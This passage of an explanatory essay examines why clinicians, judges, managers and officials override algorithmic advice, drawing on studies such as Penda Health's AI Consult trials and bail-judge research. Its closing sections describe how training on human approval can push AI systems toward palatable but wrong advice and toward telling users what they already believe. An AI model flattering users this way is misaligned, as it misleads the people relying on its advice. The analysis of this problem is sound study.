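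If politics were at work, clinicians would override advice most often where it threatened their interests, but override rates can easily differ for other reasons. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down common painkillers. Rheumatologists overrode 57% of these warnings and emergency doctors 4%. That gap could come from specialists defending their territory or from differences in their patients' histories. Prescribers overrode 60% of the warnings about patients who had taken such drugs before and only 4% of the rest, and a rheumatologist's patients have often taken them for years. Doctors may have reasoned that the drug had done these patients no harm so far, or they may have renewed the prescription out of habit.

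Clinicians are probably also less likely to ignore an alert when ignoring it takes more effort. At the hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The mandatory alerts presumably concerned more serious errors, which would explain part of this difference.

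### AI Consult at Penda Health

Two studies in Kenya examined whether clinicians follow an AI system whose advice is usually good. Penda Health runs a network of clinics, mostly in Nairobi. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 Penda gave these officers a tool called AI Consult, which used a large language model to comment on a visit when the clinician asked. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's own staff checked 100 of the tool's responses and found none unsafe, but clinicians had often ignored advice that was correct and easy to act on.

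Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model checks it. A green tick means the model found no problems. A yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to open. A red alert, for problems that could endanger the patient, appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

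Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this version over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at each clinic to have the tool. For the others, it ran in *shadow mode*, in which the model checked their records and Penda logged the results, but the clinicians didn't see them.

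Penda measured adherence by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any section was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the model checks the section again and the alert normally turns yellow or green. Some alerts would clear anyway, for example because the clinician was about to record a missing temperature. Shadow mode shows how often visits end in red when nobody sees the alerts, so Penda could estimate the effect of seeing them.

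At first the tool made almost no difference, and clinicians with and without it left 35–40% of visits in red. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. They appointed a respected clinician at each clinic as a champion to coach colleagues every week. They also told each clinician their "left in red" rate and which tenth of their peers it put them in. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

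Care seemed to improve as well. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the visit records. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. During the campaign they made 12.7% fewer.

The champions and rankings may not have caused this improvement. When the tool first went live, responses were slow and red alerts didn't always appear. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and the team rewrote the model's instructions so that it no longer recommended tests the clinics didn't have. The clinicians also had an extra month of practice. Any of these changes could have raised adherence without a campaign. Chance could also explain much of the gap between 4.3% and 12.7%, because the estimates for treatment errors are imprecise.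 The reduction in errors in ordering tests was slightly smaller during the campaign than before it. Penda could have isolated the campaign's effect by starting it at only half of the clinics. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### What the rankings rewarded

If the rankings did help, clinicians' stake in their standing changed how they responded to the same kind of advice, which meets the earlier test of politics. But they may not have originally ignored the alerts for political reasons. They may just not have been reading them until the prospect of a poor ranking made them pay attention. Reading the alerts took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it.

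Clinicians rose in the rankings when they cleared red alerts, whether or not the alerts were right. The treatment alerts were informative. The independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits left in red, compared with 34% of those left in green. They found errors in the choice of tests in about 30% of visits whatever the colour, although few visits ended in red because of test choice. A clinician who ordered another test to clear a red alert would have improved their ranking, with little evidence that the patient benefited.

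A clinician can also clear some alerts by writing a fuller note, without changing the patient's care. Notes grew from about 500 characters to 600 among clinicians with the tool, and from about 400 to 490 among the others. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, which includes recording it. The physicians who looked for errors saw only the records, so better notes alone could have reduced the errors they found. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

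### Alerts that might have prevented harm

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians didn't. In three of the seven, acting on the tool's alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these was about a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing.

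Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the baby's clinician saw the alerts, so what looks like a fatal override may not have been one. The visit was early in the study, when red alerts didn't appear reliably and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

In three of the five reports from the other group, the tool raised red alerts that might have prevented the problem, but shadow mode hid them from the clinician. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, also died. The reviewers did not find that the tool's advice had caused harm in any of the 12 cases. In three, however, it had failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy.

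### A trial without a campaign

Four days after the first study ended, a randomized trial of almost the same tool began at Penda's clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. The researchers added no incentives to use it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

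The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show that the tool helped. The adjustment may have reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others.

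The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Some clinicians in the control group had probably already used the tool in the first study. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, which appeared at the first check in 45% of their visits at the start and 35% at the end. If clinicians in the control group kept what they had learned from the tool, the difference between the groups would shrink.

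Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as safe and appropriate, definitely or mostly, in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial report doesn't state how adherence differed between good and bad advice, but the counts in one of its diagrams allow a calculation:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
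|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Clinicians fully followed 180 of the 918 good recommendations, or 19.6%, and 9 of the 42 bad ones, or 21.4%. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.92, so the advice they followed fully was no better than the advice they received. If partly followed recommendations also count as accepted, clinicians accepted 78% of the good advice and 60% of the bad, a ratio of 1.3. Both ratios are uncertain because there were only 42 bad recommendations. The first could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.7.

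The clinicians seem to have had some ability to recognize bad advice, since they rejected 40% of it outright compared with 22% of the good advice. But they also rejected more than a quarter of the recommendations in the panel's top category (130 of 494).

The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. This figure overstates the problem, because 487 of these 716 decisions were to follow the advice partly, which could include doing the most important thing the tool recommended and skipping the rest. The panel may also have been too hard on clinicians who refused the advice outright. It accepted only 18 of the 232 refusals as justified, although 26 of the 232 concerned advice that the panel had rated neutral or worse.

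Clinicians may also know things that a reviewer can't see in the records. In the first study, one clinician complained that the tool showed red alerts for injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others asked for advice that matched the drugs available locally.

### Why the clinicians held back

Neither study recorded why clinicians rejected particular recommendations, so neither shows that politics was responsible. Workload could explain much of the partial adherence. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, which left little time to do everything an alert recommended. The results show no sign that clinicians avoided following the tool too closely because they worried that colleagues think less of doctors who use AI. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey in the first study said the tool had improved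 the quality of their care, although 21 others with the tool didn't answer.

There is better evidence that clinicians dislike contradicting themselves in front of a patient. Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In tests, clinicians had often explained the plan by then and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the checks earlier, which made the advice easier to accept but no more correct. A clinician who would change the plan in private but not in front of the patient is protecting their standing, so this is a mild form of politics.

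Clinics may also have a commercial reason to reject good advice. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication also sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Patients may have been more satisfied when they got the drugs they wanted. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an antibiotic could therefore lose a customer. In the trial, clinicians with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, and those without it to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pressure to please patients could explain why the tool changed so little. Agweyu and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that clinicians prescribe antibiotics for fever out of habit.

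### Advice that changes nothing

Patients on dialysis often have anaemia, so their doctors adjust the dose of a drug that raises haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Too little of the drug leaves patients tired, while too much raises the risk of death. A company that runs dialysis clinics built an AI system that recommends a dose after each monthly blood test. *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, Preti's doctoral thesis, analyses 584,379 of these recommendations from eight European countries. Doctors accepted 55.3% of them.

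Doctors were about 30 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation to keep the current dose than one to change it, other things being equal. They also preferred advice that matched clinical guidelines. They accepted more than 90% of recommendations when haemoglobin was clearly above the target range, where the guidelines say not to give the drug and the system nearly always agreed. They accepted fewer than half when haemoglobin was below the top of the range, where the right dose is more a matter of judgement. Doctors therefore followed the system most when they would probably have made the same decision without it.

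Fear of blame could explain this pattern, as in the Kentucky bail hearings. A doctor who changes a dose because of an algorithm has more to explain if the patient gets worse than one who leaves the dose alone or follows a guideline. But leaving the dose alone is also easiest for a busy doctor, and advice that matches a guideline is more likely to be right. The records don't show which of these explanations is correct.

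One result counts against a political explanation. Doctors became more likely to accept a recommendation the longer they had been at the company, once the analysis allowed for a general decline in acceptance over the years. Preti had expected experienced doctors to accept less advice, partly because it might threaten their professional identity.

Differences between clinics accounted for 20.3% of the variation in doctors' acceptance of computer advice, and differences between individual doctors accounted for 9.1%. A clinic's senior doctors might influence how their colleagues respond to the advice, but clinics can also differ in their protocols and in how busy they are.

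### Juniors and seniors

Interviews suggest that senior doctors influence whether their juniors follow computer advice. Huang, George and colleagues (2023), in *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, interviewed 30 doctors in India and 15 in Singapore about a proposed AI tool for choosing antibiotics. A junior doctor in Singapore said that if the senior clinician doesn't want to follow the tool, "you as a junior do not have a choice". The senior makes the final decision and carries most of the legal responsibility.

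This is clear evidence of hierarchy but weaker evidence of politics, because a junior clinician may be protecting their own position or deferring to someone better informed. The same is true of the nurse in the earlier example, who doesn't report a sepsis alert because a senior doctor dislikes the tool.

In a hierarchy, one person's opinion can determine many decisions. Suppose a consultant distrusts an AI tool and supervises ten junior doctors, who all override it to avoid an argument. In the hospital's records, ten doctors would seem to have rejected the advice independently, though only the consultant had formed an opinion. If the consultant distrusts the tool in general rather than judging each case, the juniors will reject its correct recommendations along with its wrong ones.

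The same deference can raise adherence if seniors like the tool. A consultant in India told Huang and colleagues that the hospital's doctors already teach their juniors to consult its antibiotic guidelines, and would use a new resource if someone showed them it was good. Some senior doctors in both countries worried instead that juniors would follow the tool without thinking.

Yang, Cheng and Kuo (2025), in *Qualitative study on physicians’ acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, interviewed 17 kidney specialists and trainees in Taiwan who use a rule-based system that recommends doses for anaemia. The doctors estimated that they adopted between five and nine of every ten recommendations, and said that peers' opinions and superiors' instructions influenced them. Most reported alert fatigue, but all said the system was helpful and that they intended to keep using it. However, the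 interviewer was a senior specialist in their department who led the research, so hierarchy may have affected their answers as well as their treatment decisions.

### Work for one department, benefits for another

The clearest conflict between departments comes from Duke University Hospital, where the leaders of the intensive care unit wanted to prevent overcrowding. Research had shown that patients with a particular type of heart attack didn't need intensive care, so a team spent a year building an AI tool to help emergency doctors identify these patients and send them elsewhere. The tool failed within three weeks of its launch. One emergency doctor said "we don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job", according to Kellogg, Sendak and Balu, who describe the case in MIT Sloan Management Review.

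The intensive care unit would get most of the benefit, while the emergency doctors had to enter data into a system outside their normal routine. Senior managers and intensive care staff could also see what the tool had recommended for a patient and whether the emergency doctor had followed it. The emergency doctors resented this because the people watching hadn't examined the patient.

The doctors' resentment of outsiders is good evidence of politics, since it concerned who controlled the decision. But the tool may have failed because of the extra data entry, which busy doctors would have disliked even if their own department had asked for it. Duke could have tested this by filling in the data automatically, still letting other departments see the doctors' choices, and checking whether the doctors used the tool.

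Duke's developers handled a similar request differently. Cardiologists wanted emergency doctors to send home patients with low-risk pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, instead of admitting them. This time the developers asked the emergency doctors what they needed. The doctors' main difficulty was arranging follow-up appointments, so the developers worked on making that easier. Hospital leaders also began measuring emergency doctors on how well they identified these patients. These changes gave the doctors less work and more credit, so if they welcomed the second tool, it would be hard to tell whether the reduced work or the credit mattered more.

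Emergency doctors also objected to Duke's sepsis tool because they wanted the final say on the diagnosis and on ordering tests and drugs, so the developers designed it to leave these decisions to them. This probably made the tool more acceptable, but it means a nurse who phones a doctor about an alert has to persuade them to act. Caution and workload could explain the delays in these calls described earlier. The nurses' attempts to gauge doctors' moods are better evidence of politics.

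Duke used a different kind of intermediary for alerts about chronic kidney disease. Primary care doctors were already receiving too many alerts from other systems, so the hospital created a job for a clinician who monitors more than 50,000 patients. When the tool flags someone, this clinician reads the patient's chart and contacts their doctor only if the risk seems real. This should reduce alert fatigue, and the clinician has no obvious stake in whether the doctor agrees. But if the clinician wrongly dismisses an alert, the patient's doctor will never know about it.

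## Whether overrides improve decisions

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians were no more likely to fully follow good alerts than bad ones, but the panel had rated only 42 alerts as bad. Researchers outside medicine have run larger studies of whether overriding an algorithm improves decisions.

Overrides can make decisions worse even if reviewers accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. In the earlier example of experts and novices, the novices rejected a larger share of the wrong advice than of the correct advice, but still made fewer right decisions than if they had always followed the AI system. Evidence that overrides make decisions worse is therefore not enough to show that reviewers ignore correctness.

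### Bail judges against an algorithm

The most thorough measurement comes from the bail study mentioned earlier, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Review of Economic Studies, 2025). Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. Judges received a report on each defendant with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

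A judge may disagree with an algorithm just because the judge is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the alternative was to release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The better decisions were those that led to less misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. This is a fair standard because the law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

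The selective labels problem complicates this comparison because nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues got around it using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so judges working the same shifts saw similar defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then drew a line through the points to estimate the misconduct rate at 100% release. By repeating this for defendants below each risk score, they estimated how the algorithm would have performed at every release rate they needed.

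The line has to be accurate beyond the judges it is based on, but the researchers seldom had to extend it far because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, a simple points system, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When the judges were compared with a more sophisticated machine learning model, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

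An estimated 69% of judges would have had less misconduct (missed court dates or new crimes) if they had released the same number of defendants at random. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Overall, the judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If that estimate is right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges were detaining the safer defendants. The 14.7% could easily be a point too low, in which case the two groups were about equally risky. Either way, the results come close to supporting the claim that human review doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

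Other goals, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally, do not seem to explain the judges' results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

### What set the better judges apart

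The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. The two groups didn't differ noticeably in experience, gender or political party. Police work was the only background that mattered, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the differences.

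The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors do predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on race.

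Weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants they saw over the next four shifts, while the better judges hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues think that vivid events distorted the weaker judges' sense of risk. Fear of blame could have the same effect, since the case would remind judges that they might be blamed for crimes committed by people they release. But across all the judges, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. That looks more like stereotyping, unless judges expected less blame for a white defendant's crimes.

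Politics also doesn't obviously explain the gap between better and weaker judges, since they worked in the same court and faced the same newspapers. Some may have feared criticism more than others, but worrying about a missing telephone number would not improve a judge's standing.

### Letters that cities stopped sending

Organizations can also waste good advice without anyone deciding against it. The best evidence comes from American cities that tested changes to their letters and emails, with no AI involved. For example, a city might simplify a letter about unpaid traffic fines and see whether more people paid. Between 2015 and 2019, a team of behavioural scientists helped 30 cities run 73 such randomized trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos later asked each city department whether it had used the new version after the trial, and only 27% had (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2023).

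The results of the trials made surprisingly little difference:

| Result of the trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| No benefit, or a harmful effect | 25% |
| Benefit, but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Statistically significant benefit | 30% |
| Effect in the smallest third | 17% |
| Effect in the middle third | 28% |
| Effect in the largest third | 38% |

The rise across the three effect sizes was not statistically significant. Researchers and officials had predicted a much steeper rise, from 13% to 49%.

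What mattered most was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 new versions of existing messages (67%) but only 6 of the 52 messages that were new to the city (12%). The percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report imply the following counts:

| Type of message | Adopted without a significant benefit | Adopted with a significant benefit |
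|---|---|---|
| Existing | 5 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| New | 5 of 29 | 1 of 23 |

Counting messages with a significant benefit as correct recommendations and the rest as wrong gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for all 73 trials but 2.0 for existing messages. This measure is rough because a trial can be too small to prove that a message is worth sending. But it suggests that cities paid attention to evidence when they had to choose a wording anyway. For new messages, evidence of a benefit didn't seem to make adoption any more likely, and cities dropped two that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

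DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the lower adoption of new messages to inertia. A city that already sends a letter every year has staff and a routine for sending it, so changing the words is easy. A city that sent a letter only for a trial has to set up a new routine, and if nobody does, it stops sending the letter. Consistent with this, cities that failed to adopt a new message generally sent nothing, rather than a version they liked better. The adoption gap between new and existing messages was about the same for emails as for paper, so postage can't explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

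Politics is a less likely explanation because officials had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. The staff who would have to adopt the message had usually helped design it. When cities tested several versions and adopted one, they chose the most effective in five cases out of six, which they probably wouldn't have done if their reasons were political.

This is good evidence that organizations can lose correct advice without any politics. It doesn't show that politics rarely matters in city government, because an idea that offended someone powerful would probably never have reached a trial. Leaders' priorities also mattered. In a survey, city officials said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and that reminders and stronger evidence would help least. One explained that if managers don't expect employees to evaluate their work, "it falls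 off their priority list." Those employees might act on the same evidence if their boss cared about it, so inertia is harder to distinguish from politics than it seems.

Keeping staff who had worked on the trial may have helped a little. Cities adopted 33% of messages when at least one of these people was still in the department and 19% when none were, though this difference could be due to chance. Overall, the cities got only about a third of the improvement they would have seen if they had adopted every message that worked.

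### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Company managers override good advice, often with poor results, even though companies lose money by ignoring it and so have more reason than city governments to follow it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The firms especially wanted people who would stay, because half of all hires left within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

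After a workplace began using the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers at the same workplace who had similar applicants. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

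Some managers may have made more exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak. This is normally hard to check because a firm can't observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but some of the applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month. Yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer than the red one did, and green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, which could be due to chance. People who still want a job after a month's wait may be unusually keen to keep it, although Hoffman and colleagues found no link between longer waits and better workers.

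The data don't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant turned the job down. That is less likely in months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the results were similar when the researchers looked only at those months. Managers might also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. But at the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers.

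### Merchants who knew something about demand

Overrides can be harmful on average and still improve some decisions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This fits the other car-parts experiment described earlier, in which merchants had a greater advantage over a forecasting system when it had little sales history to learn from.

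It may also matter which part of the decision people can change. In another experiment at a chain selling spare parts, merchants could adjust the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that these adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with using the software alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix. A merchant may know that a garage chain is about to place a large order, but be worse than an algorithm at working out how many parts each shop should hold. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so they can't show that results improved because merchants adjusted forecasts instead of overriding the tool.

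Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the reduction was large, while raising one was more likely to make it worse. A sales manager might raise a forecast for a political reason, such as getting more stock, or just out of optimism.

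### Hotline workers who resisted wrong scores

The strongest evidence that reviewers can recognize bad advice comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for risk. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been wrong, often because database searches had returned a zero where there should have been a record.

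*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the score that staff saw with the score the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The workers had unusually good means of catching these mistakes because they had heard the call and could look up the records that the tool had failed to count. A worker who can see that a parent has a criminal record will probably be suspicious of a low score, but would find it harder to notice that a tool with accurate records had given one of them too much weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool would have produced without the fault, not with what later happened to the children. Their results show that staff noticed when the tool malfunctioned, but not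 that staff judged risk better than a working tool.

Reviewers may also catch mistakes in one direction only. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenders.

### Advisers who knew their students

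College advisers often know things about students that aren't in any database. At Georgia State University, a trial gave 520 students intensive advising, supported by software that predicted which students were at risk. After six years, these students were more likely to have graduated than the 517 who received ordinary advising. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 5,269 meetings to find out whether the advisers' own knowledge had contributed to this result.

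The researchers looked for cases where an algorithm would not have distinguished between two students, but their adviser treated them differently and their later results also differed. For example, an adviser might send only one of two similar students to a career counsellor after learning that this student was losing interest in the degree. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted" in this way. The advisers' notes support this, since they often mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

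This is weaker evidence of expertise than it sounds. If advice helps whoever receives it, students who get it will do better even if the adviser picks them at random. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that their test is necessary but not sufficient, and that records alone can't prove expertise. The software identified students at risk but didn't settle how to help them, so the advisers were mostly deciding what it left open, not overriding it. Only five advisers took part, all with special training. Ten other institutions ran the same trial without a significant benefit.

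### Why the results differ

The claim that acceptance is unrelated to correctness is roughly true for the bail judges but false for the hotline workers. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, so extra information can't fully explain the difference. People also need to know how much that information is worth, which is easier to learn when they see how their decisions turn out. The Georgia State advisers met each student about ten times. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, and when someone they had released got into trouble, the case generally went to another judge. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. No study here tested feedback directly, but a lack of it would explain why these judges and managers didn't become good at using their discretion.

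The type of work probably matters too. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to skilled jobs, where a manager's judgement could be more valuable, and cite research in which it was. The workers they studied did simple tasks alone, and a questionnaire can predict performance in that kind of work fairly well. An AI system that recommends closing a sales team has far fewer similar cases to learn from, so the managers who know the team may have more to add, though they also have more to lose from the decision.

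None of these results shows that politics was the reason some overrides turned out badly. In the model that Hoffman and colleagues use, a manager who favours applicants with shared interests looks the same as one who trusts their own interviews too much, because both make exceptions that turn out badly. Only the first puts personal preferences ahead of the firm's interests, and that is political only if the manager gains standing, resources or authority from it.

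A firm could learn more about why managers override the AI by telling some managers how long their past hires against its recommendation had stayed, and paying others a bonus for hires who stay. The information should help more if the overrides were honest mistakes. If managers already knew that their favourites tended to leave, only the bonus would give them a reason to stop overriding.

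## How AI systems and their developers adapt to what gets accepted

Reviewers accept some AI recommendations and override others. Each override affects one decision, but a record of thousands can also change the advice an organization gets later. Buyers may drop a tool whose advice their staff keep rejecting, and developers train AI systems on people's reactions, which changes what the systems recommend.

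Filtering an AI system's recommendations does not change the system. If the head of sales blocks a recommendation to close her team, the system can make it again next year, and a new chief operating officer might implement it.

Choosing between tools affects which ones stay in use, although it too leaves each tool unchanged. Suppose a company tests two tools on 100 recommendations each, and its reviewers consider only palatability. One tool is right 80 times and reviewers accept half of its advice, so the company follows 40 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. The other is right 70 times, but reviewers accept 80% of its more palatable advice, so the company follows 56 correct recommendations and 24 wrong ones. If a wrong recommendation does as much harm as a correct one does good, the less accurate tool produces slightly more net benefit (32 units against 30). Even a buyer who cares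 only about results might choose it, which gives developers a reason to make their tools' advice more palatable.

Training can have a much larger effect than filtering, because it can apply the reviewers' preferences over and over again. Take a type of question where the correct recommendation is unpalatable and the palatable one is wrong. An AI system starts by giving the wrong one 20% of the time. Reviewers accept 60% of the palatable recommendations and 40% of the unpalatable ones, so 27% of the advice they accept is wrong. The developer then retrains the system to imitate the accepted advice, which means that 27% of its next recommendations are wrong, and does the same again after each new batch:

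| Rounds of retraining | Recommendations that are palatable but wrong | Recommendations that reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 44% |
| 1 | 27% | 45% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 5 | 65% | 53% |
| 10 | 94% | 59% |

The reviewers' preferences never change. They would still accept 40% of the correct recommendations, but by the tenth round they hardly see any. The acceptance rate has risen by then, which the company could easily mistake for an improvement.

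The same process improves advice if reviewers favour correct recommendations. If they accepted 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, ten rounds would take a system from 80% correct to 99.6%. A system trained on approval could therefore become excellent at the questions its reviewers judge well and worse at the few where the right answer would hurt their interests, and its overall accuracy might still rise throughout.

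### Yes men

Employees also adapt to what their bosses approve of, and they may do so even when the boss wants the truth, as Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). Overcoming Bias's *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model, which works like this:

1. A boss wants to know a number, such as how much closing the sales team would save. She has a rough estimate and asks an analyst for a better one.
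2. She can't see how hard the analyst works, and nobody will ever learn the true number. She can check his figure only against her own.
3. She therefore pays him more the closer his figure is to hers. If he has no idea what she thinks, this works well. As long as her errors are as likely to be high as low, his best guess at her figure is his best estimate of the truth, and working harder brings him closer to it.
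4. If he finds out roughly what she thinks, he can earn more by moving his figure towards hers.

Suppose the analyst calculates a saving of $500,000 but has heard the boss mention $300,000. He might report $350,000. The boss may suspect he adjusted the figure, but she can't work out what he found unless she knows how much he had heard.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay. Its employees would have less reason to work hard, but they would also have less reason to tell the boss what she already believes. The desire to conform is also likely to make firms centralize more decisions.

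Much of this also applies to an AI model that learns from human ratings. Raters often can't check an answer, so they may judge it partly by what they already believe, and a user's message often reveals what the user believes. Training makes the kinds of answer that people rated highly more common, even if the model has no desire for approval.

The comparison is weaker where somebody can check the answer. A developer can run a program that a model has written and reward the model only if the program works, whatever anyone thinks of it. Developers also reward agreement for a different reason. Prendergast's boss does it to get the analyst to work, whereas developers use ratings because they contain information about what people find helpful.

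### Advice for people who may not follow it

An AI system could also take its reviewers' likely reactions into account by design. If reviewers will follow only some of its advice, the best recommendation may not be the best action. In this invented example, the system has three options for the duplicated sales report:

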